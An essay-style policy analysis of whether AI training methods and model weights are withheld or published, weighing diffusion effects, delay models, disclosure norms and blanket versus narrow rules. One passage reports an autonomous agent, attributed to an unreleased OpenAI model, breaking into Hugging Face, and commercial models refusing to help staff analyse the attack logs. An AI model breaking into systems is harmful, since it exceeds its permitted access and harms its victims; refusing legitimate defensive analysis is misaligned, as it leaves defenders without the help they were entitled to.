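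Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a slowdown must last many years because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Such a slowdown would last much longer than the American lead over China, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal, with the MIRI draft as one possible model. If Lifland is right about the time needed, rules for a few companies would leave too much research unrestricted. There is less reason to restrict universities under Amodei's plan, which needs less time, but the plan relies on companies learning to make each new generation of models safe within the months they gain.

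## Who gains and who loses when a method is withheld

Withholding a method only buys time, so its value depends on who has to wait and what everyone else does in the meantime. The case for control rests on four premises:

1. The method brings a dangerous capability nearer.
2. Withholding it delays the people who might do harm with that capability.
3. Other people use the extra time to prepare.
4. The delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

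Someone who is 70% confident in each premise and treats the premises as independent should give the whole argument about a 24% chance of being right. That may still be enough, since a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a modest sacrifice.

### Wider access and higher performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect allows more developers to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect allows every developer to achieve better performance on the same budget, so the biggest spenders reach levels nobody has reached before.

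In an invented example, ability X takes 10²⁵ FLOP with existing methods and a more advanced ability, Y, takes 10²⁶. A new method then cuts the compute needed for each to a third.

| Developer | Computation available (FLOP) | Worth with the new method | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Already had X, now reaches Y |
| Start-up | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Reaches X |
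| University group | 10²² | 3 × 10²² | Reaches neither, but can do three times as many experiments |

The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, partly because chips became cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a recent program, nanochat, that matches GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost.

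Some methods mainly widen access, while others also advance the frontier. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* puts distillation in the first group and DeepSeek-V3's main innovations in the second, because those innovations should still help in the largest training runs. University research probably leans towards widening access. Cunningham and colleagues observe that academic labs already do some work on making better use of small training runs.

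A sceptic can object that a typical method hardly hastens any particular danger. A 1.3-fold saving is worth about three months of ordinary progress, and most people who use the method will train harmless models. Some dangers also depend little on the cost of training large models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

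But small savings accumulate. Ten methods that each cut the cost of a dangerous ability 1.3-fold would together cut it almost 14-fold if their gains multiplied, though in practice the gains usually overlap. The first premise is therefore much easier to defend for a whole field's output than for a single paper.

### Who waits longest

The second premise fails if the people who might do harm can get the same capability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem for a developer deciding whether to release an AI model's weights. The analysis covers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get; and scattered defenders, such as maintainers of free software.

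If the developer withholds the weights, each group may still find a substitute through theft, distillation, its own research or another company's release. The chance that a group has found one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is its yearly rate of finding substitutes. Immediate release would raise that chance to 100%, an increase of e^(−λt). The table applies this formula to Commey's baseline rates after one year.

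| Group | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Has one after a year | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 13 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% | Almost 100 points |

Commey's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when their λ is higher than the defenders'. But release may still be the worse choice, because opportunists gain the most from it and nobody can recall copied weights. Commey therefore gives each of four policies a score, where higher is better, by adding up its benefits and harms, discounting later years, and subtracting a one-off penalty for irreversible losses.

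| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of 2,048 settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument. With a wider range of inputs, controlled access was best in 32.3% of settings, and with a narrower range in only 7.7%. It was best in 2.5% of settings when the assumed harm from opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes. Reviewers can use the model to identify what they need to find out, but nobody can yet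 use it to decide whether to publish.

Some of this reasoning applies to methods as well as weights. A published method is just as hard to take back, and withholding it still delays some people more than others. But a training method is useless without chips, data and skill, so opportunists and small defenders both gain little until somebody releases a model trained with it.

Commey's results weaken the case for publishing methods immediately. When Commey added a lag between release and use, immediate release with safeguards beat the defenders-first policy only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries. A well-funded adversary would usually get a training method working sooner than a volunteer would. Developers can train a model to refuse requests, but they can't build safeguards into an equation, so immediate release with safeguards, the policy that won most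 often, has no close equivalent for methods.

The benefit of withholding a method depends largely on which developers one fears. Large labs and states can often rediscover a method, so withholding a university paper may delay them very little. Small groups would wait longer, but they were probably further from a dangerous capability to begin with. Supporters of control can answer that delaying only small groups still reduces the number of developers who might be careless or malicious.

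### Whether anyone uses the time

Commey also calculates the chance that a defender puts protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the period of early access ends:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defender's yearly rate of finishing the work, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the period in years. At the baseline, μ is 2.5, so the work takes just under five months on average. A three-month period succeeds 42% of the time, a six-month period 60% and a full year 70%. No period, however long, succeeds more than 72% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), a year succeeds only 11% of the time.

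The formula assumes that defenders know what to do. They did with the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, but they would not with a faster way to train models. Researchers who withhold their work don't necessarily help, either. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents for hacking. Researchers released their code or prompts for 27 of the papers and withheld them for the other 27. In each half, only four papers reported a specific protective step, such as disclosing a vulnerability, limiting access or giving defenders advice about language models.

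Defenders could still prepare for stronger AI in general. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and using the leading developers' stronger models to counter threats from weaker ones. Countering threats with stronger models relies on the performance effect, and it may fail where attack is easier than defence. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

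In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes software flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. Commey points out that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were fixed. Without those figures, nobody can say how much protection an extra three months would give.

### What the delay costs

When a method like FlashAttention is withheld, the most direct loss for a university with a fixed budget is the experiments it can't afford to run. By the training times in the FlashAttention paper, 1,000 days of computing on one A100 chip is enough for about 46 training runs of the small GPT-2 model with FlashAttention, but only 26 with the faster of the two older programs. Safety researchers who train models would lose the same share of their experiments.

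Each run without FlashAttention takes about 384 more chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour and draws 400 watts, that comes to about $770 and 154 kilowatt-hours. Withholding efficient methods would make each task more expensive, but it could reduce the industry's total energy use if, as Epoch AI argues, cheaper training makes larger training runs worthwhile. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI computation rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving. However, spending might have grown anyway, and in ordinary energy markets efficiency usually reduces total use.

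Secrecy also makes results harder to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that governments increasingly rely on published safety claims, while outside assessments are still limited. It proposes that when full release would be dangerous, authors give selected people controlled access and make narrower claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure. At one level, authors publish their evidence but remove dangerous prompts, attack details or model weights.

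Publishing results while withholding the details suits safety tests better than efficiency methods. Researchers can report how often a model gave dangerous answers without publishing the answers. But someone has to run an efficiency method to confirm that it gives the same result in less time. A few trusted reviewers could do this in private, but they would miss faults that appear only when thousands of people use the code on different machines.

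Defenders may lose tools too. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later identified one of its unreleased research models as the main cause. Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but those models refused because the records contained real attack code. According to Commey, the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. This is one incident, and it concerns access to weights. But developers of open models also depend on published methods, so controlling methods could leave defenders with weaker tools.

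The same tools are cheap for attackers. Commey cites British government estimates that one long test of hacking skill costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Nobody has measured whether cheap models help attackers or defenders more.

### Power in the labs that keep their methods secret

A control on outside publication would leave the large labs' private research untouched. Whether it would also widen their lead depends on what they can discover for themselves. Suppose published methods double the value of everyone's computation each year, and one lab's private methods add a further 1.5-fold. After three years, each of the lab's operations is worth 3.4 times as much as anyone else's. Now suppose a control cuts the yearly gain from published methods to 1.5-fold:

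- If the lab never finds the missing methods, its advantage is still 3.4-fold.
- If the lab finds all of them and keeps them secret, its advantage grows to 8-fold.

The second case is more likely for a lab with thousands of chips and AI systems that do research. The large labs are also disclosing less. Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* reports that an index of their transparency fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The Information (2026) describes a campaign by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, to encourage academics to publish openly in response.

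Regulators have trouble seeing what labs do with models they never release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee these models but can get it only by overseeing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs report what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

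Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to slow down together. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, summarises a mathematical model of two companies whose race may end in a disaster that ruins both. If trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. Faster news of what a rival is doing eventually helps them stop, but at intermediate levels of trust it can first make matters worse, because each company prefers to wait until the other has stopped. The companies need to share how far they have got and whether they have stopped, and they could do this without publishing their methods.

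### How much should labs disclose?

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call on AI companies to publish information about AI systems that do AI research. This would include how much of the work AI does, how often people review it, how computation is divided between tasks, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They warn that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power in one company, or give it a large advantage in hacking or persuasion.

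Fist and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical risks are manageable, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts. They make an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies have not made. They also don't want the law to compel companies to disclose this technical information, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and incidents.

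Some people who worry more about the spread of capabilities would accept ordinary academic publishing but oppose releasing a method that drastically cut the computation needed for a given capability. They would also withhold a large advance in AI's ability to plan and act alone over long periods, because they think today's systems are safe partly because they lack this ability.

Under both positions, companies would publish routine findings and hold back some breakthroughs. The positions conflict over results that look like routine measurements but can also be used as training recipes. For example, Fist and colleagues would like companies to publish the best way to divide computation between stages of training. The Chinchilla correction was a result of this kind. A company could describe in broad terms how it divides its computation without revealing the formula, though competitors might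 still learn something.

### A blanket rule or a narrow one

A blanket rule would delay every capabilities paper, while a narrow rule would delay only those that greatly reduce costs or teach a model specific dangerous skills. To compare the two rules' errors, take an invented example in which a field produces 1,000 papers a year and one of them is dangerous. Reviewers under the narrow rule recognise the dangerous paper 60% of the time and wrongly delay 2% of the others. The unit of harm is the harm done by delaying one harmless paper.

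| Rule | Harmless papers delayed | Chance of stopping the dangerous one | Harm above which the rule beats having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | About 20 | 60% | 33 |
| Blanket | 999 | 100% | 999 |

The blanket rule is better than the narrow one only if publishing the dangerous paper would do at least about 2,450 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. If withholding the paper prevents only a tenth of its harm, because someone else soon finds the method, the threshold rises to about 24,500. People who think a single method could contribute to human extinction may believe the harm would be even that large, but people who mainly expect fraud and hacking probably won't.

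The example favours the narrow rule by assuming that the danger lies in one paper. If the danger comes from many small improvements, a narrow rule could miss all of it. A rule that covered only tenfold savings would let through all ten of the 1.3-fold methods described earlier, and would have let through FlashAttention. A blanket rule would catch all of these and avoid arguments over whether work like DPO counts as safety research.

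A narrow rule also depends on measuring a method's benefit correctly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain was about eightfold in a small, easy test but about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. A reviewer who applied a tenfold threshold to a small test could therefore have approved the transformer, the most important method in the field. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that some methods might reduce performance in small models but improve it in large ones.

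Outside researchers would rarely reach such a threshold. A member of Sanderson's team writes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. A rule for large savings would therefore apply mostly to the labs, which already keep many of their methods secret. As a precaution, it would place little burden on universities because it would seldom apply to them.

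A rule about dangerous abilities would probably affect outsiders more often, because a few people can build a hacking agent on somebody else's model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests where such a rule might draw the line. It treats some research on testing for dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but says methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share".

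Authors can't be relied on to apply that line themselves, even when they recognise the danger. In 31 of the 54 papers in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, the authors acknowledged that their work could serve both attack and defence, and in 19 of those 31 they released the code or prompts anyway. Some may have done so because they thought defenders would benefit. Authors who didn't mention the problem released their code or prompts in only 8 of 23 papers.

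The list of dangerous skills would also need regular revision. Fist and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, so a rule against publishing work on long tasks that AI does on its own would cover a growing share of ordinary product development. For efficiency methods, a small test can mislead, so reviewers could ask for results at several model sizes to see whether the gain grows.
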